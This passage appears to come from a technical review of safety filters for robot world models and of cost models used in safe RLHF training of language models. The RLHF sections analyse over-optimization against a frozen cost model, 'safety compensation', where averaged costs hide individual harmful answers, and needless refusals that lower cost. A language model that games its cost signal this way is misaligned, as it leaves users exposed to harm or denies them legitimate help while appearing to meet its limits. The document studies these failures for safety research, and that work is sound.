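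The cap weakens the guarantee further. For the hardware experiments, Cao and Bansal's theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This limits prediction errors but does not directly limit accidents. Like other fixed thresholds, the cap may also lose its calibration once the filter starts to intervene. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

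In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods'. Cao and Bansal then changed the time between the model's steps or delayed its camera images. Their method then had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and often stalled before finishing the task.

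In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed recordings under four filters, in 480 runs total. Under ordinary conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed recordings. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new method and UNISafe still rescued many, but ACoFi and the ordinary filter rescued few. When the camera images were ten steps old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many as the new method. The extra search roughly doubled the computation time, to 40 milliseconds per step.

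An observed error shows that the prediction differs from the encoder's latent, but not which is wrong. When images were delayed, the encoder's latent was out of date. A large error also doesn't always mean danger. In one tomato run, the error spiked because the tomato bounced unpredictably while the arm was grasping the dustpan. And if the encoder discards information about a hazard, as in the maze that Mootz and colleagues studied, the error may stay small while the danger grows. Apart from its initial caution, the method becomes more careful only after a bad prediction.

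### Recognized danger or ignorance

Suppose UNISafe stops a robot from pulling out a Jenga block, and a person reviewing the decision sees only that the value was negative. The world model may have predicted that the tower would fall, or the small networks may have disagreed about an unusual but harmless movement. Only a predicted fall is evidence that the system had learned to recognize the danger.

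This ambiguity could affect many decisions. In the block-plucking task, the proportion of overridden actions rose from 7.2% to 37.7% when unfamiliar steps counted as failures. Unfamiliarity probably explains most of the increase, but the difference isn't an exact measure of its effect because the robots took different paths under the two filters. In one driving task, Seo and colleagues had to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity outside the map's borders. Leaving the map was a safe way to avoid the obstacle, but the method would have treated it as a failure because it was unfamiliar.

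Reporting separate numbers for known hazards and unfamiliarity would help. UNISafe already checks the next step's disagreement and safety value separately before deciding whether to intervene. But logging those checks wouldn't fully separate hazards from unfamiliarity, because the value function learned from a margin that combines both. A low value could still come from an unfamiliar step further ahead.

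Training a separate value function for each problem would create the same difficulty that HRA's heads have. Suppose turning left leads to a hazard margin of 1 and a familiarity margin of −1, and turning right leads to a hazard margin of −1 and a familiarity margin of 1. Each separate value would be 1, since the robot can avoid either problem alone. But it can't avoid both, so the combined value is −1.

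Both numbers should therefore come from the same imagined run. The system could predict what happens if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows its fallback policy, and report the lowest hazard margin and the highest disagreement along the way.

| Lowest hazard margin | Highest disagreement | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Below threshold | The model predicts a known kind of failure |
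| Negative | Above threshold | The model predicts a failure, but the prediction is doubtful |
| Positive | Above threshold | The model's prediction of safety is doubtful |
| Positive | Below threshold | The model predicts safety, but all the networks may be wrong |

The slippery patch belongs in the last row, so a report should also include the recent gap between predictions and observations. For Cao and Bansal's filter, the two numbers could be the value at the predicted latent and the radius of the ball around it. If the predicted latent has a value of 0.6 and the filter intervenes only because a large ball contains a value of −0.1, it intervened because of uncertainty about the model. If the predicted latent has a value of −0.1, the model predicts danger.

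Cao and Bansal plotted the ordinary and pessimistic values side by side and decoded the worst latent in the ball into an image, which showed the vase toppling. This makes the decision easier to understand, but the image shows the worst case the search found, not what the model predicted. They acknowledge that some latents in the ball may not correspond to a physically possible state.

An auditor could test the hazard margin and the disagreement with scenes that separate danger from unfamiliarity. A harmless move with an oddly colored block might raise the disagreement but should leave the hazard margin positive. A dangerous pull on a familiar tower should make the margin negative while disagreement stays low. If only the disagreement changes with dangerous moves, the filter may still prevent accidents, but it gives no evidence that the system recognizes the hazard.

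## Shared and separate representations of danger

A safety filter that takes a latent as input can respond only to information the encoder has kept. Designers can give the filter the planner's latent or train a separate encoder for it. This choice affects how well the filter detects danger and whether an auditor can learn anything about the planner from the filter's estimate.

### Missing temperatures and hidden rice

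In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. One world model learned from color images alone and another from color and infrared images. Each had a filter based on a reachability value. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the color-only filter left it on the hotplate 85% of the time.

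A color camera can show melted wax but not its temperature, so a filter that relies on color images may learn to avoid visible signs of failure rather than the failure itself. In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot area, but the color images show the burn only after it leaves. The color-only fallback policy stopped the vehicle inside the hot area, where it overheated without any image showing a failure. With infrared images, the policy drove the vehicle out in time.

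To measure how much safety information the images contained, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe moments using the encoded image. Their score is

[H(Y) − L] / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label before seeing the image and L is the classifier's average log loss on new images. A score of 1 means the image settles the question, and 0 means it doesn't help. If 10% of moments are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits, and a classifier with a loss of 0.37 bits scores about 0.2.

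Color images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Their ordinary accuracy looked much closer, at 87% and 97%, because most moments are safe. The score is a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more.

It also covers only the present moment. In a second task, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Color images scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see, but they don't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the color-only world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

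For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too, so the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, up from 15%, yet the information score was 0.15, no better than before. The new model was better at predicting the results of the arm's movements, but it still couldn't detect the temperature. The arm lifted the pan earlier than with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures. An auditor could conclude that this system had learned how to prevent overheating, but shouldn't use its safety value as a measure of temperature.

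The rice experiment used a conformal threshold set to limit missed spills to about 12%. Both the filter with touch and the color-only filter let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it 60% of the time and the color-only filter 18%. Because calibration controlled missed spills for both filters, the lack of touch data led to more needless refusals instead.

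### Hazards that the camera sees and the encoder drops

An encoder can also discard a hazard that is visible in the image. Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent, which doesn't require them to keep everything in the image. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that a standard version of this training can reach its lowest possible loss even when the encoder discards every unstable motion, such as a pole starting to fall. They address this by also training the model to reconstruct the agent's actions from the first and last latents of a sequence. In linear systems, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can influence within that time.

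But some hazards are outside the agent's influence. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, give a counterexample in which a latent identifies the agent's actions perfectly but merges two states that call for different actions. This can happen when the latent keeps only what the agent controls. Such a latent could easily omit a fixed obstacle, since a robot's movement usually reveals its actions whether or not there is an obstacle further on. Some encoders are also designed to discard details. The one in *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops visual features that don't matter for the task, which helps the planner cope with changing backgrounds.

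A world model's prediction error doesn't reveal these omissions. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a cart that balances a pole while an encoder records only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Two runs start with the pole in the same position but the cart at different positions and speeds. The latents and actions are identical throughout, so no monitor that receives only those can distinguish the runs. Yet the carts run off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.

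### Counting the overlap

The cart example relies on knowing the true state, which robot logs rarely include. Mootz and colleagues therefore developed a measure that needs only logged actions labeled safe or hazardous. Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so they group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is a small example:

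| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. To stop every hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C, including those 50 safe actions. It can accept everything in A, so it doesn't need to refuse any other safe actions.

The proof for any number of cells is the same. If cell j contains a_j safe actions and b_j hazards, a filter that misses nothing must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

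D₀ = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The bound holds only for a filter that misses no logged hazard. If the filter in the example could miss 20% of hazards, it could accept cell B and refuse only 20 safe actions. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. For any encoder, it would be 100% if all actions shared one cell and zero if each action had its own. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but means little for one encoder by itself.

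### Three filters in the same maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filters for a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. At the start of each episode, a block appears in one of seven squares and stays there. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two camera images that show the block. Each action is a series of five pushes, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses it. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

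The filters read different latents:

- The planner's latent comes from a world model trained with Toso and colleagues' method and no safety labels. Agrawal and colleagues likewise compute their safety value on the latent of an already trained world model.
- The jointly trained latent comes from a second version of that world model, which also learned to predict the safety labels. *SafeDreamer* (2023) is an earlier agent whose reward and cost critics both read the world model's latent.
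- The separate safety encoder is a smaller network trained only for safety. It compresses the same observations into 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two.

Each latent got a classifier of the same design and a conformal threshold for a 2% miss rate.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
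| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap when Mootz and colleagues halved or doubled the number of groups of latents. The planner's latent may have high overlap partly because it stores many details unrelated to safety, and the grouping follows them. A trained classifier can still make different decisions for latents in the same group, which is why the filter on this latent refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%.

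The 600 scene pairs are a more direct test. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, speed and action, but the block is in a different square, so the action is a hazard in only one of them. A filter separates the pair if it rejects the hazard and accepts the safe action. In the planner's latent, the distance between the two scenes was about 0.001% of the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. It was about 1% for the jointly trained latent and 88% for the separate encoder.

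The filter on the planner's latent refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. It treated the safe and dangerous scenes in each pair alike, so it was responding to something other than the block, presumably the ball's position and speed. An auditor who tested only the dangerous scenes would find that the filter stopped 81% of them and might wrongly conclude that it recognized the block.

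The number of safe actions refused is harder to interpret, because it also depends on the classifier. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than with the separate encoder. Those positions contain all the relevant information, but the encoder's 20 numbers are apparently easier for a small classifier to use.

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the goals that the block didn't cut off. It reached 39% with the filter on its own latent, 32% with the jointly trained latent and 72% with the separate encoder. The separate encoder also cut the share of episodes ending in contact with the block from 11% to 1%, and with a wall from 37% to 6%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, probably because they often kept the ball from making progress.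 The separate encoder used a different classifier in this test, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

These results all come from one environment and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent only once each. Joint training may work better elsewhere. In *Latent Safety Filters*, encoders for the cart learned to preserve its position when their training included a term for recovering it, which cut the error in the recovered position from 14 centimeters to less than 1. Those encoders had an easier task because they received the cart's exact state instead of images and learned from its exact position instead of a yes-or-no label.

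The 2% limit also applies to hazards like those in the random logs. A planner chooses different actions from those in the logs, so the hazards it encounters may be easier or harder to detect.

### How a 2% miss rate can hide the block

The filter on the planner's latent could miss so many block hazards and still meet its target because most hazards involved only walls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block. If the filter misses 15 of those and 3 of the other 900, it misses 1.8% overall.

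*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives a general formula for this. If one kind of case makes up a share m of the total and fails at rate p_G, while the rest fail at rate p₀, the overall rate is (1 − m)p₀ + m p_G. It stays below a limit τ as long as

m < (τ − p₀)/(p_G − p₀).

If p₀ is 0.3% and the limit is 2%, a filter could miss every hazard of one kind and still stay within the limit, as long as that kind made up less than 1.7% of all hazards.

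The same thing happens outside robotics. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a system that suppresses intensive care alarms under a 5% risk limit. The system met the limit overall, but the risk was 7.5% for recordings without a usable pulse signal and 2.9% for complete recordings.

Designers can calibrate each group separately. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) did this for groups defined by which data sources were available, which kept the risk in the worst group to 3.4% or less. With a single threshold for all groups, that risk was between 10.8% and 12.8%.

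For the maze, a designer could calculate one threshold from wall hazards and another from block hazards, then use the stricter one. But a conformal threshold for a 2% miss rate needs at least 49 examples of the hazard it is calculated from. If the block causes a tenth of all hazards, the designer would have to log about 490 hazards to get 49 from the block, and would first have to suspect that the block was a problem. The stricter threshold also wouldn't help the filter recognize the block. On the planner's latent, the filter would catch more block hazards only by refusing more actions wherever the block might be.

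### Accurate about danger or faithful to the planner

The separate encoder is the best danger detector in the maze, but its danger score is poor evidence about the planner, which never receives the encoder's output. When the block moves into the ball's path, this score usually rises, so some part of the system has detected the block. The score computed from the planner's own latent stays almost the same, correctly indicating that the planner doesn't represent the block.

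Separate networks are likely to differ in this way. Garcin and colleagues measured what actors and critics encode when they stop sharing a representation. Information about which action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor's representation and fell by 48% in the critic's. Information linking one moment to the next fell by 96% in the actor's and more than quadrupled in the critic's. Their critics predicted reward. A separate safety encoder learns from different labels, so it should resemble the planner's encoder even less.

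Interpretability researchers call a classifier trained on the planner's latent a probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, and that a failed probe may just be too weak to find it. The nearly identical latents in the maze are therefore better evidence than the failed classifier, because they don't depend on which classifier the researchers chose. The latents did differ slightly, so a sensitive enough network might still detect the difference. But the planner compares predicted latents with the latent of its goal, and such a tiny difference is unlikely to change its choice.

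Even if a probe found the block in the planner's latent, an auditor would still have to test whether the planner used that information. In the CoinRun studies, the actor and critic shared most of their network and still disagreed. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a suitable test, which changes a network's internal state along the direction the probe reads, then compares the network's output with the correct output for the new value. Some accurate probes fail this test because they read directions the network doesn't use.

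Joint training can teach a latent about danger, but the resulting estimate can be both accurate and faithful to the planner only if the planner uses that latent too. In the maze experiments, the planner always used the original world model, so the jointly trained latent wasn't evidence about the planner. If the planner had switched to the new latent, the estimate would have described the new planner, and the auditor would still not know what the old one represented.

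An auditor can learn more by testing whether the planner's latent and a separate encoder each distinguish the scenes in a pair. If only the separate encoder does, the camera captured the hazard but the planner's encoder lost it, so the planner needs different training. If neither does, the robot's sensors may never have picked up the hazard, as with the temperature of the wax, and the robot may need another sensor.

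When the separate encoder's filter is on, the system as a whole brakes for the block, so it is fair to say that the system treats the block as dangerous. But if someone removes the filter, nothing the separate encoder has learned about the block will affect where the ball goes.

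## Cost models used to train language models

Developers have to base a language model's cost signal on people's judgments of whether its answers are harmful, because no instrument records harm in text the way a simulator logs collisions. They then train a network to predict those judgments.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to write answers that get high scores from another network, which has learned from people's preferences. Usually one score covers everything people care about. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits it into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm.

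### Separate labels for help and harm

The annotators first labeled each answer safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the questions made annotators agree more often, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they used one ranking for both. They still disagreed about safety a third of the time, and a network trained on their judgments also learns from those disagreements.

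The cost model reads a prompt and a finished answer and outputs a single number, C. For a pair in which the annotators found answer h more harmful than answer l, its training loss is

loss = −log σ(C_h − C_l) − log σ(s_h C_h) − log σ(s_l C_l),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term rewards the right ranking. The other two reward a positive score for a harmful answer and a negative score for a safe one.

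The ranking term depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can't determine where zero is. The label terms do that. In this example, one answer is harmful and the other safe:

| Score of harmful answer | Score of safe answer | Ranking loss | Label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 1.38 |

The ranking is equally good in both rows, but the loss is much higher in the second because the safe answer's cost is above zero. Dai and colleagues explain this by imagining an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. Each label then works like one more comparison, in which a harmful answer should have a higher cost than the imaginary one and a safe answer should have a lower cost.

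If the scores were calibrated, σ(C) would be the chance that an annotator labels the answer harmful, so a score of 2 would mean 88%. The size of the score doesn't measure severity, because minor and grave harms get the same label. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that also read images, where annotators focused on different parts of a picture and labeled it inconsistently. The paper added three grades of harm: minor, moderate and severe. Training a filter on these grades instead of yes-or-no labels raised its accuracy from 78% to 85% and cut the share of safe content it wrongly flagged from 47% to 20%.

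### The cost model and the cost critic

The language model receives the cost model's score only after the last token. Working out which earlier tokens led to a harmful answer requires an estimate of the final score at each token, which a cost critic supplies. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes both the cost model and the critic. The cost model stays frozen during this training, while the critic keeps learning by temporal differences as the language model changes.

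Suppose a language model has written the first few words of an answer to a dangerous request. From there, it refuses 80% of the time and helps 20% of the time, and the cost model scores refusals at −10 and helpful answers at +5. Without discounting, a perfect critic would output −7. If further training made the language model refuse every time, the critic's correct output would fall to −10, but the cost model would still give each finished answer the same score.

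In Safe RLHF, the critic's target also reflects how far the language model has drifted from its earlier version. Training penalizes this drift, and Dai and colleagues add half of the penalty to the cost. With their settings, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 40 since the start of training has 2 added to its cost. A harmless answer scored at −1 would then have a total cost of +1, so someone who read the critic's output as a danger estimate could mistake drift for harm.

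Neither number directly measures what the language model itself treats as dangerous. The cost model is a separate network of the same size, trained on human labels. The critic learned how the language model's answers tend to turn out, so its estimate is more informative about that model's behavior, but it is still a forecast made from outside the model. The finished language model runs without either. To learn what the language model represents about harm, an auditor would have to examine its internal state, as the ForeSight experiment did.

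As usual, the constrained training limits average cost with a Lagrange multiplier. Dai and colleagues adjust the multiplier using a moving average of the cost model's scores rather than the critic's estimates. The constraint can therefore look satisfied because of an error in the cost model, but not directly because of one in the critic.

### Before and after Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave both safe and harmful answers, and ran the process three times. Each round collected new answers and labels and trained a new cost model. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts to expose weaknesses in the latest language model. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

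| Cost model | Right ranking | Right side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Unified, all rounds | 70.4% | 85.8% |

The drop in the second column after round 1 happened when the harder prompts were introduced, although each round had its own test data. An accuracy of 86% also doesn't distinguish safe answers marked harmful from harmful answers marked safe.

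Two sets of results show the language model improving. The unified cost model's scores for Alpaca's answers were split almost evenly across zero, while nearly all of the final model's answers scored on the safe side. However, the final model was trained against networks closely related to the unified cost model, so these scores are not independent evidence. Human annotators labeled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Their labels are much stronger evidence because the language model could not directly exploit the annotators' mistakes during training. The human result applies to prompts from 2023 and to a model far weaker than today's.

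New labels in every round probably helped. If the language model produced a kind of harmful answer to which one round's cost model gave too low a cost, annotators could label examples of it for the next round. An online cost critic corrects its estimates in a similar way, but here people catch the harm before the model is in use.

### Safe answers with alarming words

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a user asks how to obtain sensitive information from government databases, and the answer is a refusal that calls the idea "dangerous and unethical". A person labeled this safe, but the cost model scored it at 0.70, on the harmful side. In another, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model gave a score of 0.80 to an answer that suggests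 calling a locksmith.

These examples show that the cost model can mark a refusal as harmful, but not that particular words were responsible. The model also takes the prompt as input, and both prompts concern something illicit. A more convincing test would replace "unethical" with a milder word, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the score falls below zero.

The paper's larger counts are hard to reconcile with earlier measurements. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, the cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers as harmful, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was therefore 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported about 86%. Pandit and colleagues also found that it rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own language model as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues had measured 90.6% with a released Safe RLHF cost model. The prompts differed, but a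 language model trained to lower a score is unlikely to do that badly on it. The Safe RLHF scores in the paper's examples all lie between 0 and 1, although the original scores have no such limits, so a mismatch in scale or cut-off may be part of the explanation. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the counts are weak evidence of how often the cost model flags safe answers as harmful.

### Can rankings overwhelm the labels?

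Pandit and colleagues also claim that the loss is at fault. K answers to one prompt form K(K−1)/2 pairs but have only K labels. They argue that as K grows, the rankings outweigh the labels and can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the answer is slightly worse than another safe one.

The original loss instead includes both labels in every pair. Five answers form ten pairs, and each answer appears in four of them, so its label counts four times rather than once.

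Suppose all the answers in a set are labeled safe and the highest-scoring one has C = 0. The slope of the loss shows how strongly each term pushes that score up or down. In every pair that includes this answer, the label term pushes its score down with a strength of σ(0) = 0.5. If the annotators found it the more harmful of the two, the ranking term pushes its score up with a strength of σ(C_other), where C_other is the other answer's score. This strength is at most 0.5 because C_other is at most zero. If the annotators found it the less harmful of the two, both terms push its score down.

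The label pushes down harder as the score rises above zero. At C = 1, it pushes down with a strength of 0.73, while the ranking can't push up by more than 0.5. The loss therefore can't be at its lowest while any answer in an all-safe set scores above zero, regardless of the size of the set. The same holds for the safe answers in a set that also includes harmful ones, provided the annotators rank the harmful answers as worse, because those comparisons only push the safe answers' scores down.

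The paper reaches the opposite conclusion through its choice of weights. Its example fixes one safe answer at −0.9 and asks where the loss would put another safe answer that is slightly worse. For a set of five answers, it counts the comparison between these two ten times, once for every pair in the set, and the second answer's label five times. The best score is then about 0.1, on the harmful side. But only one of the ten pairs compares these two answers. If every comparison brings its label along, as in the original loss, the best score solves

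σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C),

which gives C = −0.45. Repeating the comparison doesn't change this, because the label repeats with it.

In another calculation, Pandit and colleagues reverse the order of the answers in the ranking term. They treat the first answer as the safe one, whereas Safe RLHF puts the more harmful answer first. They calculate a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model has scored correctly, to show that the loss heavily penalizes correct scoring. With Safe RLHF's order, the loss for that pair is about 0.44.

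So the loss function doesn't have the flaw they describe. A trained cost model can still give safe answers a cost above zero, because it has to use the same weights for every prompt and its annotators sometimes contradict one another.

Their alternative may also be better in practice, whatever the reason. They trained a cost model on safe and harmful labels alone and replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They then tried every combination on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts that test whether a model will give harmful answers. People and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the results.

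| Cost model | Training method | Safe, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| Labels only | Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| Labels only | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe answers by 14 percentage points, as judged by people who had no part in producing the score. The new cost model had a different loss, but it also started from a chat model that its developers had already tuned for safety, and it learned from 2,500 examples chosen to include this kind of prompt. Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain safety classifier as the cost signal, and found it much less effective than their combined loss when they used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the judge. Together, these results suggest that the training examples and the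 starting model may matter more than whether the loss includes rankings.

### An average can hide harmful answers

Dai and colleagues first stated the goal that every answer should have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. Peng and colleagues show that a model can meet this limit while still giving harmful answers, which they call "safety compensation". For example, if a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is harmful.

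Refusals make the problem worse because a language model can lower its average cost by making an already safe answer more cautious, which doesn't make anyone safer. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers scored as unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost didn't make the model safer.

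Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers in the example then count as 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the penalty stays until the second answer improves. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty applies the same function after averaging, so the average of −2.5 becomes 0 and the penalty disappears. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation.

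### High confidence in the average

Another response is to demand stronger evidence that the average really is below the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit and then calculates an upper bound on its average cost from m new answers:

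bound = mean + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the method reports that it has found no solution. Under the test's statistical assumptions, the chance of approving a model whose true average is too high is at most δ, for example 10%.

The bound applies to the average cost, so it gives little information about individual answers. Suppose 4,000 test answers have a mean cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the bound is about −0.8, so the model passes a limit of zero. If the costs follow a normal distribution, 46% of the answers still have costs above zero.

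HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, leaving out the loss terms that use labels. Adding 5 to every score would not change this loss, but it could make a language model that passes the safety test fail it. Zero therefore no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful, and a guarantee that the average score is below zero has no clear meaning until someone checks the scores against labels. Pandit and colleagues' concern about safe answers with positive scores applies more to this cost model than to the one they criticized.

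In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. In a single trial at each of five limits, it met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and found HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46 cases, Safe RLHF's in 29 and no difference in 25. So the improvement also appeared outside the cost model's scores, although 100 prompts are too few to be certain how large it is. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts after release as in training. That mix could change, since users may rephrase their requests or ask for harmful things more often.

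### Better scores without safer answers

A policy trained to lower a cost estimate tends to learn behavior that the estimate wrongly scores as low-cost, and a frozen cost model can't correct those errors during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book on the method, calls the result over-optimization. As training continues, the learned score keeps improving, while the quality it stands for improves at first and then gets worse. This differs from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized language model still gets better scores on new prompts, but the scores no longer match what people want.

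Peng and colleagues scored each model with both a Safe RLHF cost model and GPT-4, which allows a partial check. RePO used that same cost model in training. SACPO, another method in the comparison, trains directly on preference data without using a cost model's scores. All the models in this table started from Alpaca-7B.

| | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
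| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The two columns of percentages come from different sets of prompts, so the gap between 90.6% and 51.2% doesn't mean that the cost model missed 39% of answers. The ranking of the methods is more informative. Safe RLHF did better than SACPO on the cost model's scores but worse according to GPT-4, which is consistent with over-optimization.

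Two other results count against over-optimization as the explanation. RePO also trained against the cost model and came first in both columns. When Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF did better than SACPO in both. Over-optimization may account for some of Safe RLHF's advantage on Alpaca, but a difference between the prompts could produce the same reversal. As with cost critics, a more direct test would track how the gap between the scores and people's judgments changes during training.

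### Choosing answers by their cost

Developers can also use a cost model after training, to choose among answers that a language model has already written. In July 2026, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, proposed a way to set the balance between reward and cost. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. In its simplest form, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest

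r − λc,

where r is the reward model's score and c the cost model's.

Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0, the system returns the first. At λ = 0.6, the value LARA found for one of its language models, the totals (reward minus λ times cost) are 2.6 and 4.2, so it returns the second. The choice changes at λ = 1/3.

To find λ, the developers collect several answers to each of a small set of prompts. In the theory behind the method, raising λ never raises the average cost, so a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. In tests, smaller values let the average cost exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The limit again applies to the average, so a very low cost on one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. The same paper mentions a 2026 method, RAD, that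 constrains the whole distribution of costs instead.

Here the cost score affects what the user sees, but as with a robot's safety filter, the language model itself doesn't respond to the score.

The tests on 1,024 prompts also produced the clearest recent case of cost scores improving while another model's ratings changed little. Safe RLHF's unified cost model, which hadn't chosen the answers, scored those chosen at λ = 0 as very harmful and those chosen at LARA's value of λ as much less harmful. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated the same answers for harmlessness from 1 to 10, and its ratings hardly changed with λ.

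Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Across all the methods they tested, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. They conclude that the judge tends to merge the two qualities, so its ratings barely reflect an improvement in one at the expense of the other. They recommend relying on the cost model to test whether a system meets its limit.

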